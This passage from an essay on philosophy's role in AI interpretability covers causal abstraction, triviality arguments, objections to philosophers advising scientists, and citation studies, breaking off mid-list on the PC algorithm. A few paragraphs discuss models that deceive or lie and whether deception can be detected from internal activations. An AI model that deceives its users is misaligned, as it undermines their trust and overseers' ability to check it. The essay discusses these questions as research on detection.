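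The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because they do not perform the task. This makes the result more worrying, since the map must have learned the task during its own training. The two smallest models could not do the task even after full training, yet the researchers could still align the algorithm with them. The 410-million-parameter model began to succeed only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers gave near-perfect scores throughout the model's training. The scores for rotations roughly followed the model's improvement and came close to perfect only once it had finished training.

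Sutter and colleagues see why this might be a reason to allow only rotations and other linear maps, but they say they can't justify the restriction formally. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear map will miss it, but if researchers allow non-linear maps, they have no principled way to decide how complicated a map can be. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

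Linear maps can also mislead researchers. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which a linear map combines causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable researchers are looking for. In one test, a more flexible type of linear map found a pathway by which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Even when a map finds such an imitation, the network may store the real variable in a way the map cannot reach. The paper therefore still recommends more flexible maps where simple ones fail, along with harder tests.

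### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Philosophers had met a similar problem decades earlier. Many of them held that the mind is a kind of computation, so they needed to say when a physical object carries out a computation. An early answer was that it does so when we can map its states onto a program's states so that the two change in step. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that this condition is far too easy to meet. Suppose a program alternates between states A and B, while a rock passes through four physical states, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If we define A as "1 or 3" and B as "2 or 4", the rock runs the program. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in its molecules would match the program's structure. Philosophers call these triviality arguments because, if they succeed,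 saying that a brain computes tells us nothing about it.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the mapping must also cover states the rock could have been in but wasn't. From each of those, the rock would have to move to the state the program specifies. He showed that this condition is still too weak for simple programs that take no input, because any object containing a clock and a dial would run all of them. He therefore required a program's states to have parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the object, with the right causal relations between the parts.

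An alignment in causal abstraction meets much of what Chalmers required. Its variables correspond to separate parts of the network, or of a redescription of it, and interventions test what would have happened if those variables had taken different values. The theorem still applies because a complicated redescription can play the same role as "1 or 3" in Putnam's argument.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) draw this comparison in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They describe the theorem as essentially an even stronger triviality argument, since it holds even under the causal requirements that many philosophers had expected to block the older arguments. Icard led the writing, and Harding is the philosopher whose three criteria for representation appeared earlier. Sutter and colleagues do not draw the comparison themselves, and they cite none of Putnam, Searle or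 Chalmers.

### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's consequence. They say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under some permitted redescription, and they are inclined to keep this definition even if every redescription is permitted. But they say that not all true claims that a network implements an algorithm explain much.

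Their example is a second system for the task with two pairs. It records whether the first pair match, then works out the final answer from all four objects in a single step, without separately checking the second pair. But we can define a new variable for the second pair, which has the value "match" whenever the first pair's result and the final answer are both yes or both no. If the first pair match and the answer is no, for instance, the second pair must differ. The system, redescribed with this variable, implements the algorithm that checks both pairs. Most people would feel that it doesn't really implement that algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard think that this feeling is about which explanations are good, and should not change the definition of implementation.

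If explaining a system means knowing what would happen under interventions, as Woodward's theory holds, then it is hard to reject the redescribed system, because researchers can control it exactly as the algorithm specifies. Setting the new variable may require changing several of the system's rules at once, but the intervention still works. Excluding such cases requires a standard that interventionism does not supply. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention two that philosophers have proposed: allowing only "natural" groupings of states, or first deciding on independent grounds what the states represent.

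They prefer a standard based on prediction. Researchers almost always want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after more training, not just to explain a fixed list of its answers at one moment. Suppose a child who has learned the task with shapes and faces now sees a pair of arrows. If the explanation is right and she checks each pair separately, she should succeed, because she only has to recognise whether the arrows point the same way and the rest of her method will work as before. An algorithm that appears only under a contrived redescription gives no basis for such a prediction.

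They cite an experiment on language models in which researchers used only linear maps to locate the variables a model relied on, and could then better predict its behaviour on altered versions of a task. One task was to decide whether a price lies between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira. A result from Sutter and colleagues is also consistent with the reply. Their flexible map, trained on one set of names, worked on new sentences with those names but had low accuracy on sentences with different names. A researcher who tested it only on familiar names would have missed this failure.

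The reply gives experimenters a test to run but leaves much of the dilemma unresolved. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that an explanation will generalise if it uses states that are "native" to how the system works, though which states are native is close to what researchers wanted to learn from causal abstraction. Testing on new inputs helps only as far as they differ from the old ones, and a larger map trained on more names might pass the test that this one failed. Geiger, Harding and Icard offer no general rule for limiting maps, because they expect the right limits to differ between tasks and kinds of system. They add that in 2025 nobody knew of a variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, which suggested that linear maps were a reasonable place to start.

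### Would the older debate have exposed the problem sooner?

A reader of Putnam would have had reason to ask what limits the choice of mapping in any definition of implementation. The theory Geiger and colleagues published in 2023 allows any reversible function, so the question applies to it directly. The older debate could plausibly have prompted someone to look for a theorem like Sutter's earlier.

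Knowing this debate may not have made a large difference, though. A reader who took from Chalmers that causal and counterfactual requirements solve the problem would have expected causal abstraction to be safe, because it was built on those requirements. Icard, a philosopher, co-authored the 2023 theory, and the problem was still missed. Putnam's argument about rocks also could not establish whether a map of practical size would find a false alignment in a real network, so Sutter and colleagues had to train the maps to find out.

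Within interpretability research, people who use probes had also argued since at least 2019 about how powerful a probe can be before it learns the task itself instead of revealing what the network encodes. Sutter and colleagues present their work as a revival of that argument, which they note was never settled. The probing researchers had identified the problem but not solved it, and roughly the same was true of the philosophers. Geiger and others had already applied distributed alignment search to random networks, and sometimes scored above chance with rotations alone. Sutter and colleagues tried the same thing with more powerful maps.

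## What are the objections to philosophers intervening in a science?

Most people who have objected to philosophers advising scientists were thinking about physics, neuroscience or the study of the mind, rather than interpretability. They objected to different things that philosophers do, so some of their objections apply to work on trained networks much better than others.

### "Philosophy does not help working scientists"

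In "Against Philosophy", a chapter of *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992), the physicist Steven Weinberg wrote that he knew of nobody active in advancing physics since the Second World War whose research had been significantly helped by philosophers. He didn't attribute this to laziness, because physicists learn whatever they need, and he had himself stopped work to study subjects as different as differential topology and Microsoft DOS. He thought that when philosophers had helped physicists, it was mostly by protecting them from other philosophers' preconceptions.

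Weinberg complains that philosophical doctrines outlive their usefulness. Descartes held that bodies affect one another only by contact, which was a great improvement on explaining nature by gods and demons. But his followers then had trouble accepting Newton's theory that the sun pulls on the earth across empty space. Positivism, the doctrine that theories should refer only to what can be observed, also both helped and hindered physics. It helped Einstein in 1905, when he asked how anyone could measure whether two events were simultaneous, and it helped Heisenberg found quantum mechanics in 1925. But Ernst Mach, the physicist and philosopher from whom Einstein had learned it, never accepted atoms because nobody could observe them.

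Positivism also kept Walter Kaufmann from discovering the electron. In 1897, he and J. J. Thomson each measured the ratio of electric charge to mass in cathode rays, the glowing beams in early vacuum tubes, from the way the rays bent. Kaufmann's figure was more accurate, but because he was a positivist, he reported only the ratio. Thomson concluded that he had found a particle, looked for it elsewhere, and found the same ratio in particles from heated metals and radioactive materials. He also made an early measurement of their charge, and historians credit him with the discovery.

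In *The Grand Design* (2010), Stephen Hawking and Leonard Mlodinow declared philosophy dead, arguing that philosophers had not kept up with science.

The physicist Carlo Rovelli (2018), in *Physics Needs Philosophy. Philosophy Needs Physics*, replies first with historical examples. Like Weinberg, he cites Einstein and Heisenberg, and he adds that Galileo took from Plato the idea of looking for mathematical order beneath appearances. The two agree on some of the main cases but disagree about whether philosophy has done physics more good than harm. Rovelli also says that physicists working on quantum gravity, as he does, need philosophers' help to make sense of theories without ordinary space and time. But he does not name a physicist since the war whose results depended on a philosopher, so his reply does not refute Weinberg's narrower claim.

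Rovelli's second argument, which he takes from Aristotle, is that people who deny the usefulness of philosophy are doing philosophy. "Philosophy is useless to physics" is a claim about how physicists should work, not a result in physics, and anyone who makes it has a view of scientific method. In *The Grand Design*, for example, Hawking and Mlodinow pronounce philosophy dead and then defend "model-dependent realism", according to which neither of two models is more real than the other if both agree with observation. A pluralist would say something similar about two autoencoders of different sizes.

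According to Rovelli, today's physicists got their view of method from simplified versions of Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn. From Popper they took the idea that any theory deserves study until an experiment refutes it, and from Kuhn the idea that the next revolution may overturn everything known so far. He thinks these ideas led a generation of physicists to speculate too freely, for instance about supersymmetric particles, which experiments at the Large Hadron Collider then failed to find. If he is right, physicists held on for too long to a doctrine they got from philosophers, which is roughly Weinberg's complaint. Rovelli concludes that physicists need better philosophy, but the same history could equally support the view that they need less of it.

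Physics may be a poor guide to whether interpretability needs philosophy. *Understanding Quantum Mechanics (Beyond Metaphysical Dogmatism and Naive Empiricism)* (2020) quotes Sean Carroll, a physicist who supports the philosophy of physics, as granting that the vast majority of physics gets by without it. But most physicists work with quantities such as mass and charge, which they have long known how to measure. Interpretability researchers say that models believe, deceive and introspect, and they have no agreed way to measure any of these. *Science and Philosophy* (2013), by another theoretical physicist, argues that branches of science need philosophy in different ways and that treating them all like physics does harm.

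Weinberg's rule also already has exceptions in interpretability research. Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism changed the datasets that later researchers used to test truth probes, and Woodward's theory of causation shaped the definitions of causal abstraction. Machine-learning researchers chose the word "belief" themselves, so it would be unfair for Weinberg to reply that the first case was just philosophers clearing up trouble caused by another philosopher's word.

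His story about the electron is still useful to them. A researcher who followed Kaufmann would report a probe's accuracy but refuse to say that the model represents anything, so would have no reason to test whether the model uses the information. Azaria and Mitchell made the opposite mistake when they inferred belief from a probe's accuracy alone. Thomson also went beyond his data, but he then did the experiments that justified his conclusion.

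### "Armchair arguments cannot show that a research programme will fail"

Philosophers have sometimes told scientists that a whole line of research cannot work. In *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Anthony Chemero calls an argument "Hegelian" if it concludes that a scientific approach will fail, based on little or no empirical evidence. The name comes from a story that Hegel used a series of numbers to rule out a planet between Mars and Jupiter, and that astronomers promptly found the first asteroid there. Astronomers ignored Hegel, but Chemero finds such arguments everywhere in cognitive science. In a passage quoted in *Philosophical arguments about methodology*, a linguist's blog post, he remarks that nearly everyone in the field is working on an approach that someone else has shown to be hopeless. Chemero takes this as a sign that cognitive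 science is still immature in Kuhn's sense. If so, we should expect to find Hegelian arguments in interpretability too.

One of his examples is about neural networks. In the 1980s, researchers who modelled the mind with small networks called themselves connectionists. Their rivals, the "classical" theorists, thought of the mind as a program that operates on symbols. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defended the classical view. Their best-known argument has five premises.

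1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. To have a thought is to be in a state that represents something.
4. The two thoughts go together because their representations have the same parts in a different arrangement, as the two sentences do.
5. Connectionist theories do not give mental representations this kind of structure.

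They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought.

Fodor and Pylyshyn support the second premise by imagining someone who learns English from an enormous phrase book. This person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, which is never true of a native speaker. Connectionists already accepted the third premise, since they labelled the units in their networks with what those units represented.

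For the fifth, suppose a network represents "John loves the girl" by switching on three units, labelled "John as lover", "loves" and "the girl as beloved". To represent "the girl loves John", it would need units for "the girl as lover" and "John as beloved". The units "John as lover" and "John as beloved" have nothing in common except a word in their labels, so a network could have the units to represent the first sentence but not the second.

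Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed one exception, that a network might be the hardware on which a symbol system runs, as a computer's circuits run a word processor. In *Systematicity redux*, the philosopher Brian McLaughlin (2009) presents the result as a dilemma for connectionists. If they can't explain why thought is systematic, their theory is inadequate, and if they explain it by building a symbol system out of a network, they haven't offered an alternative to the classical theory.

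Chemero calls Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument only "nearly" Hegelian. They report no experiments of their own on the first premise, which they think nobody can plausibly deny. But they admit that whether animals are systematic too is an empirical question, and say they are prepared to bet that they are. They would be surprised by an animal that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but never the one in which the triangle is larger. A critic complained in *The "EC = Science, Anti-EC = a priori speculation" meme 4* (2010) that the label "Hegelian" lets Chemero set the argument aside without working through its details. The complaint is fair, because calling an argument Hegelian doesn't tell us which premise is false.

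The fourth premise is weaker than it looks. Fodor and Pylyshyn defend it mainly by saying that there seems to be no other explanation. But *Analogy, Cognitive Architecture and Universal Construction* points out that symbols do not guarantee systematic thought either. For example, a program whose only rule is to write "John", then a verb, then "the girl" operates on symbols and produces sentences with parts, but it can never produce "the girl loves John". A classical theorist has to add the assumption that the mind's rules are not like this, and a connectionist could add a similar assumption about networks.

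### What happened when networks took the test

Thirty-five years later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, claimed to have met the challenge. Baroni gives an example of the ability they wanted to produce in ICREA's *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?* Someone who knows what "twice" means and has just learned the verb "to tiktok" immediately understands "to tiktok twice". Lake and Baroni trained a network of standard design on a changing stream of small tasks that each required combining familiar pieces in new ways. They then gave people and models the same kind of problem.

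Lake and Baroni compared seven models. The symbolic models were perfectly systematic but too rigid to behave as people do, and other networks were flexible but unsystematic. Only the network with the special training was both systematic and flexible. James Devitt, writing for New York University, reported that this network did as well as the human participants, and sometimes better, and that the network and the participants both outperformed GPT-4. That comparison dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence about current models.

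The 1988 argument has lost much of its force as a prediction that networks would not generalise as people do. *Explainability Through Systematicity* agrees, but adds that the argument also concerned what kind of structure thought requires. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could be systematic, but said that it would then be running a symbol system. A test of behaviour can't rule this out. To find out, researchers would have to look inside Lake and Baroni's network for one reusable representation of "twice" that it combines with each new verb. This interpretability experiment would need an answer to the question, raised by Putnam's rock, of when a physical system really implements a program.

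Defenders of philosophy can also rightly say that the argument supplied the tests. Lake and Baroni present their work as an answer to it, and it specified exactly what a successful network would have to do. Hegel's numbers supplied no such tests. The defence is only partial, though, because nobody knows how many researchers the argument put off neural networks in the meantime.

Such arguments can also be sound but irrelevant. *Philosophical arguments about methodology* includes a recollection of a 1966 talk by Roman Jakobson, a leading structuralist. Fodor asked, somewhat angrily, why Jakobson was still advocating an approach that Noam Chomsky had shown to be inadequate. Jakobson answered that these issues were perhaps not critical to his subject, which may have been the metre of epic poetry. Similarly, a proof that language models cannot have beliefs in the human sense would not show that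 truth probes are useless for catching errors.

Williams and colleagues call the worry about armchair theorising "very valid" for philosophy that relies on a priori reasoning and "in-principle" arguments. They reply that much philosophy is no longer like that, and mention philosophers who have replicated interpretability experiments or turned concepts into tests. These examples rebut the claim that philosophers only do armchair theorising. But Williams and colleagues may have conceded too much, since the distinction between a representation's vehicle and its content is useful and nobody needed an experiment to draw it.

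The mistake in Chemero's examples was to predict from the armchair what researchers would fail to find. Such predictions are sometimes justified. Sutter and colleagues, for example, proved a limit on causal abstraction, and experimenters can rely on it to the extent that they accept its assumptions. A philosopher who says that no probe will ever find a belief should also state the assumptions behind that claim, and until then experimenters can treat it as a guess.

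### "Philosophers police language"

Some philosophers object to how scientists talk. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker complained that neuroscientists describe brains as believing, deciding and interpreting. They called this the "mereological fallacy", ascribing to a part something that only makes sense when said of the whole. A woman needs a brain to believe that it is raining, but her brain doesn't believe it, just as an aeroplane needs an engine to fly but the engine doesn't fly.

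Bennett and Hacker argue that the claim about the brain is senseless rather than false, so experiments have no bearing on it. They rely on Wittgenstein's remark that we can say only of a human being, and of what behaves like one, that it sees or is conscious. They accept that scientists can give an old word a new technical meaning, but complain that scientists then go on drawing the conclusions that followed from the old one. For example, neuroscientists speak of "maps" in the brain, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring patches of skin. That use is harmless, but asking how the brain reads the map relies on the ordinary meaning of the word.

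The philosopher Daniel Dennett answered Bennett and Hacker in "Philosophy as Naive Anthropology", an essay in *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2007). He agreed that explaining a person differs from explaining the person's parts, a distinction he had drawn himself in 1969. But he thought that parts of the brain do things enough like guessing or believing for scientists to benefit from using those words, provided they use them in a weaker sense. A scientist can explain a clever system by dividing its work among less clever parts, and theirs among simpler parts still, until each part's job is so simple that a machine could do it. Dennett also asked how Bennett and Hacker knew what makes sense. How people use a word is a fact about people, and he accused the two of settling it by what sounded right to them.

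The mereological fallacy doesn't obviously apply to the sentence "The model believes that Paris is the capital of France," because a model is not part of a person. Bennett and Hacker would have to ask instead whether the model behaves enough like a human being, and Wittgenstein's remark gives no clear answer for something that converses fluently and has no body. Their objection applies better to the title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Taken literally, the title attributes the lying to the model but the knowledge to one of its parts, which is a list of numbers.

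Dennett would ask what the description is useful for, and Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards take much the same approach. Rules about grammar might have prevented some of the experiments in this research without preventing any of its mistakes.

Bennett and Hacker's warning about old conclusions does apply to the later claim that Azaria and Mitchell's probe had revealed self-awareness, because that conclusion came from the vocabulary.

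Deception raises the same difficulty. Williams and colleagues discuss a weaker definition, on which a model deceives if it persistently gives misleading answers where users will predictably misinterpret them, regardless of its internal states. This avoids disputes over whether models have intentions or can assert anything. But researchers who adopt it have no reason to look for deception in a model's activations, because the definition doesn't depend on them. Williams and colleagues say that the hope of detecting deception from a model's internal states depends on the stronger definition.

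So Dennett seems right that researchers may say "the model believes", but they should then tell readers which consequences they intend. They might mean that the model will give the same answer when someone rewords the question, or that it will rely on the answer when it gives advice, and a model could do the first without the second.

### "The discipline rewards the wrong work"

Luke Muehlhauser published "Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline" in 2011 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. He soon became head of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had read a great deal of academic philosophy and valued some of it, particularly work by philosophers who follow the sciences closely, but he thought there was too little such work. He complained that philosophers treat their intuitions about imaginary cases as evidence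 without asking how the brain produces them, and that they spend years studying long-dead predecessors. He added that even scientifically minded philosophers use up their time defending basic points against colleagues. In a later post, he proposed training philosophers with Pearl and Kahneman instead of Plato and Kant.

Other philosophers reject parts of this picture, though they were not replying to Muehlhauser. Herman Cappelen argued in *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012) that philosophers often say "intuitively" but seldom rest a case on intuition, and usually give reasons for their verdicts. David Chalmers granted in "Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?" (2015) that philosophers have not converged on the big questions. He also considered the familiar reply that philosophy looks like a failure because the subjects on which philosophers make enough progress become separate sciences,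 as psychology did.

Dead philosophers may also deserve more credit. Rovelli notes that Einstein read Kant at fifteen, and quotes Einstein as saying that historical and philosophical knowledge gives a scientist independence from the prejudices of his generation. Putnam's argument about the rock is a weaker example, since Sutter and colleagues did their work without using it.

Muehlhauser's diagnosis fits the cases in interpretability fairly well. The philosophers who influenced experiments, such as Icard, Levinstein, Herrmann and Lederman, mostly had the kind of technical skills he recommended. Williams and colleagues accept that many philosophers lack the necessary knowledge, but reply that a growing number have a background in computer science or neuroscience, and that many philosophy of science programmes require courses in a particular science.

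That shows that suitable philosophers exist, but their departments may still not reward them for work such as adding "not" to a list of sentences and rerunning a probe, which was among the most useful things any of them did. Machine-learning researchers have bad incentives too, including the attention that a bold title attracts, and philosophers who work for AI companies come under commercial pressure. The objection gives a laboratory good reason to be selective about which philosophers it works with, but no reason to avoid those who can already do the work.

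### "Ontology should follow successful science"

The last objection comes from philosophers who call themselves naturalists. W. V. Quine held that there is no standpoint outside science from which philosophers can decide what exists. In "On What There Is" (1948), he proposed that we are committed to the existence of whatever our theories must refer to in order to be true. On this view, we should believe in electrons because our best physics requires them, and a philosopher has no authority to approve or forbid them beforehand.

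James Ladyman and Don Ross are stricter in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They say philosophers should take a new metaphysical claim seriously only if it would show how two specific scientific hypotheses, at least one of them from fundamental physics, explain more together than separately. They think much recent metaphysics fails this test and should stop.

The physicist Steven Weinberg reached a similar view. He wrote that most physicists believe the ingredients of their theories are real, but that they learned this from doing research and seldom from philosophers. The ingredients also change: in the 1930s, many physicists still described electrons as particles and light as a field, but by the 1950s nearly all of them took both to be fields. String theorists later suggested that fields are not fundamental either. Weinberg concluded that it is foolhardy to assume we know even the terms in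 which a final theory will be written.

A naturalist would tell interpretability researchers to find out which units work and to believe in those. But the researchers do not yet have a theory successful enough to show which units exist. Autoencoders work to some extent, yet the features they find depend on the autoencoder's size.

Ladyman and Ross's requirement about physics is little use here, because no hypothesis about features conflicts with physics. They do have a more helpful idea, which they adapted from Dennett. Roughly, a pattern is real if someone who describes a system in terms of it can make predictions with less information than it would take to list the data. Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts, about half of them in French. Listing the language of each answer takes 1 bit per prompt, or 1,000 bits. Now suppose that the rule "French if the reading along this direction is above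 3" is right for all but 10 of the prompts. Picking out one prompt among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so if the rule itself takes 50 bits to state, the total is:

50 + 10 × 10 = 150 bits

The direction saves 850 bits, which is a reason to count it as a real pattern in the model's behaviour. A direction picked at random would save nothing. This test could rule out many spurious features, but it would not always leave only one candidate, since "blue" and "blue square" might both save bits. Passing it also doesn't show that a pattern represents anything, because a direction that tracks accented letters might save nearly as much.

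Naturalists also leave room for philosophers to contribute. Quine thought of philosophy as continuous with science. Rovelli borrows an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath that Quine liked to quote, of a sailor who has to rebuild his boat while sailing it. Scientists revise their concepts while using them, and Rovelli thinks philosophers have tools for this. For instance, someone has to notice that "feature" is ambiguous before anyone can say what a theory of features implies.

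The naturalists' objection rules out the strongest proposal, that philosophers should supply the field's ontology. A philosopher can still argue for a particular kind of unit, but has to show what researchers could predict or change with it that they could not before.

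## How often have scientists taken up philosophers' concepts?

Nobody knows what share of philosophers' concepts scientists take up. Defenders of philosophy mostly argue from examples. In *Why science needs philosophy*, Laplane, Mantovani and colleagues (2019), nine philosophers and scientists including Rovelli, say that philosophers can clarify concepts, criticise assumptions and methods, propose new concepts and theories, and help scientists in different fields talk to one another and to the public. Their three main examples come from research on stem cells, immunity and the mind.

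### Stem cells, immunity and false beliefs

Stem cells can renew themselves and produce more specialised cells. Some cancers seem to regrow from a small population of such cells, so oncologists want to know how to eliminate those cells. Lucie Laplane, a philosopher who works partly at a cancer research centre near Paris, asked what sort of property makes something a stem cell. She found that biologists were using one word for four different properties, and that which one applies depends on the tissue.

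| Kind of property | What makes a cell a stem cell | What this suggests for treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical | Something in the cell, whatever its surroundings | Killing the stem cells should be enough |
| Dispositional | Something in the cell that its surroundings control | Killing the cells or changing their surroundings could work |
| Relational | The surroundings, which can turn an ordinary cell into a stem cell | Killing the cells is not enough, because the surroundings can make more |
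| Systemic | The whole population of cells, which maintains the property | Treating only the stem cells or only their surroundings may fail |

If Laplane is right, a drug that kills cancer stem cells will work better against some cancers than others. Hans Clevers, a stem-cell biologist, wrote in *Nature* that her analysis exposed important conceptual problems in his field and that researchers could readily apply it in experiments. Laplane and her co-authors also say it led to research on a combined therapy that targets the stem cells, their surroundings and the "checkpoints" that restrain the immune system. Another group applied her analysis to organoids, miniature organs grown from cells. The group classed the ability to form an organoid as dispositional and began developing methods to identify the human genes that contribute to it.

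So the distinction seems to have affected what some laboratories studied. Laplane and colleagues don't report that it changed how doctors treat patients, and oncologists might have tried combined therapies without it.

The immunological case began with a criticism of the idea that the immune system attacks whatever is foreign to the body and tolerates the rest. Healthy people carry vast numbers of foreign bacteria, which their immune systems recognise but do not eliminate. In 2013, the philosopher Thomas Pradeu and two scientists proposed that the immune system responds instead to sudden changes in the molecular patterns it encounters. This would explain why it can tolerate a molecule that is always present, even a foreign one. Researchers have since applied the theory to the effects of chemotherapy and to repeated vaccination of people with weak immune systems.

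In the third case, the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested an experiment. Commenting in 1978 on research into whether chimpanzees understand what others think, he noted that a good test needs someone whose belief is false. In 1983, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy, Maxi, who puts some chocolate in a cupboard. While he is out, his mother moves it to another cupboard. The psychologists asked the children where Maxi would look. If the chocolate had stayed put, a child could have answered correctly without thinking about Maxi's beliefs. The title of their paper, *Beliefs About Beliefs*, repeated that of Dennett's commentary. Psychologists have since used such tests to study child development, autism and great apes.

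This is the most convincing of the three cases, because one can trace the idea from Dennett's commentary to the experiment. (Two other philosophers, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman, suggested similar tests in the same issue of the journal.) The evidence for the other two cases comes partly from Laplane and Pradeu themselves, who both helped write the article that praises their work.

### Who cites philosophers of science?

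A few good examples can't show how typical they are. *The visibility of philosophy of science in the sciences, 1980-2018* (Khelfaoui, Gingras and colleagues, 2021), which Pradeu also co-wrote, counted citations to 17 leading journals in the philosophy of science. Half of the citations came from philosophers, 28.8 per cent from the other humanities and social sciences, including psychology, and 21.3 per cent from the natural sciences, medicine, mathematics and engineering. For journals in the rest of philosophy, only 5.9 per cent of citations came from the natural sciences, medicine, mathematics and engineering.

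The 21.3 per cent figure is the share of citations to these journals that come from scientists, not the share of scientists who use philosophy. If the journals received 1,000 citations in a year, 213 of them from scientists, and scientists made 10 million citations altogether, about 0.002 per cent of scientists' citations would be to these journals.

Share of the journals' citations that come from scientists: 213 / 1,000 = 21.3%

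Share of scientists' citations that go to the journals: 213 / 10,000,000 = 0.002%

The study measured the first share. To find out how much attention scientists pay to philosophers, we would need the second.

The citations are also concentrated in a few journals. Ten journals supplied 57 per cent of the physics citations between 2010 and 2018, and *Foundations of Physics* cited philosophers most often. In engineering and technology, which here includes computer science, the top journal was *Minds and Machines*. It publishes a lot of philosophy, including Herrmann and Levinstein's paper on four standards for belief, so some of the citations counted as engineering were probably made by philosophers.

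Many of the cited authors aren't philosophers either. Khelfaoui and colleagues identified about 170 people whose articles in these journals were cited mainly by scientists. Only 12 of them were philosophers of science, and most were scientists, such as Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist whose article on fuzzy logic appeared in the philosophy journal *Synthese*. Another 200 authors drew citations from both scientists and philosophers, and 159 of them were philosophers of science. Most of these philosophers were either among the most cited people in their own field or had published at least five papers in scientific journals.

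A scientist may cite a philosopher only as a courtesy. An author can mention a philosopher's definition of "mechanism" in the introduction and then run the experiment they had already planned. Philosophers can also influence scientists without being cited. Einstein acknowledged a debt to Hume and Mach but did not cite their philosophical works in his physics papers. Scientists also stop citing a source once everyone takes its idea for granted. For these reasons, Khelfaoui and colleagues say they measured "visibility" rather than influence. They also left out citations to books, so Woodward's *Making Things Happen* would not count however often interpretability researchers cited it.

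Williams and colleagues cite another study, by Michael Prinzing (2026), as bibliometric evidence that philosophers don't rely only on armchair reasoning. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophy*, a blog post about the study, Prinzing used a GPT model to classify the sources cited in 38,442 articles from 21 philosophy journals. Fewer than 10 per cent of articles cited any empirical work in the early 1970s, but over half did by the 2020s. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggested in a comment that the increase may simply reflect articles citing more of everything. Prinzing counted philosophers' citations of scientists, so his figures are evidence about whether philosophers know some science, but they don't measure how often scientists use philosophers' ideas.

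### Philosophers in scientific journals

Pradeu, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *Philosophy in Science*, looked for philosophers who try to solve scientists' own problems. Of the 100 philosophers most cited in philosophy of science journals, 78 had published in a scientific journal, 29 of them at least five times. In total, the team found 101 philosophers with five or more scientific papers. Scientists cited this group's papers a little under two-thirds as often as the average paper in the same field and year. The rate was highest in biology, at 84 per cent of the average, and was about half the average in computer science.

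The team then asked whether scientists had explicitly recognised any of this work as an advance. They listed papers that seemed likely to qualify and examined how scientists had cited them. This method can show that philosophers sometimes contribute to a science, but not how often, because the team examined only likely successes.

Some philosophers have made substantial contributions to physics. In 1977, David Malament proved a theorem about how the causal structure of space-time determines much of its geometry, and physicists working on quantum gravity still use it. Abner Shimony helped design experiments that test whether nature follows quantum mechanics or rival theories in which objects have definite properties and affect one another only locally. Both examples count against Weinberg's claim that philosophers had not helped physicists since the war, although Shimony also had a doctorate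 in physics.

David Hull's contribution is closer to what interpretability researchers might want from a philosopher. Biologists were arguing about whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms or groups. Hull (1980) pointed out that "unit of selection" could mean a thing that gets copied, such as a gene, or a thing whose interactions with its environment affect what gets copied, such as an organism. He called the first a replicator and the second an interactor. Biologists who had seemed to disagree were sometimes answering different questions, much as two laboratories can mean different things by "feature". The biologist Stephen Jay Gould and the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd later wrote that the distinction had clarified the debate.

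Barry Smith came closest to supplying a science with its ontology. Biologists keep large databases that link terms by relations such as "is a" and "part of", but different databases used these relations inconsistently. Smith and his co-authors (2005) distinguished relations between individual things from relations between classes. For example, "cell nucleus is part of cell" should mean that every nucleus is part of some cell, not that every cell has a nucleus, since mature human red blood cells have none. A shared project for biomedical databases adopted the proposal, and the makers of a database of chemical compounds corrected their entries in light of it. But biologists had already discovered nuclei and cells when Smith told them how to relate the two consistently, whereas interpretability researchers don't yet have an agreed list of things to relate.

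Pradeu and colleagues also found 177 articles that use philosophical tools on a scientific problem and make a scientific proposal. This figure counts attempts, since it includes proposals whether or not scientists accept them. Two-thirds of such articles have both philosophers and scientists as authors. That fits with *Pathways of Influence*, which found that working with scientists face to face was one of the most effective ways for philosophers to have an impact, perhaps the most effective. Some of this apparent effect may be due to selection, since scientists presumably prefer to work with philosophers whose ideas already look useful.

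### The PC algorithm

Clark Glymour, who had 14 papers in scientific journals by Pradeu and colleagues' count, worked with Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines to develop one of machine learning's standard tools, a way to infer causes from data when experiments aren't possible. They built on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's argument, made in the 1950s, that if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that accounts for the correlation. Air pressure, for instance, affects both a barometer's reading and the weather, so among days with the same air pressure, the reading doesn't help to predict the weather.

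In 1991, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published the PC algorithm, named after their first names. Suppose we have daily records of whether it rained, whether a sprinkler was on, whether the pavement was wet and whether anyone slipped. It rains on half of all days, and the sprinkler is on for half of all days, independently of the rain. The pavement gets wet on 80 per cent of days with rain, the sprinkler or both, and never otherwise. People slip more often when the pavement is wet.

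1. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, which gives six links.
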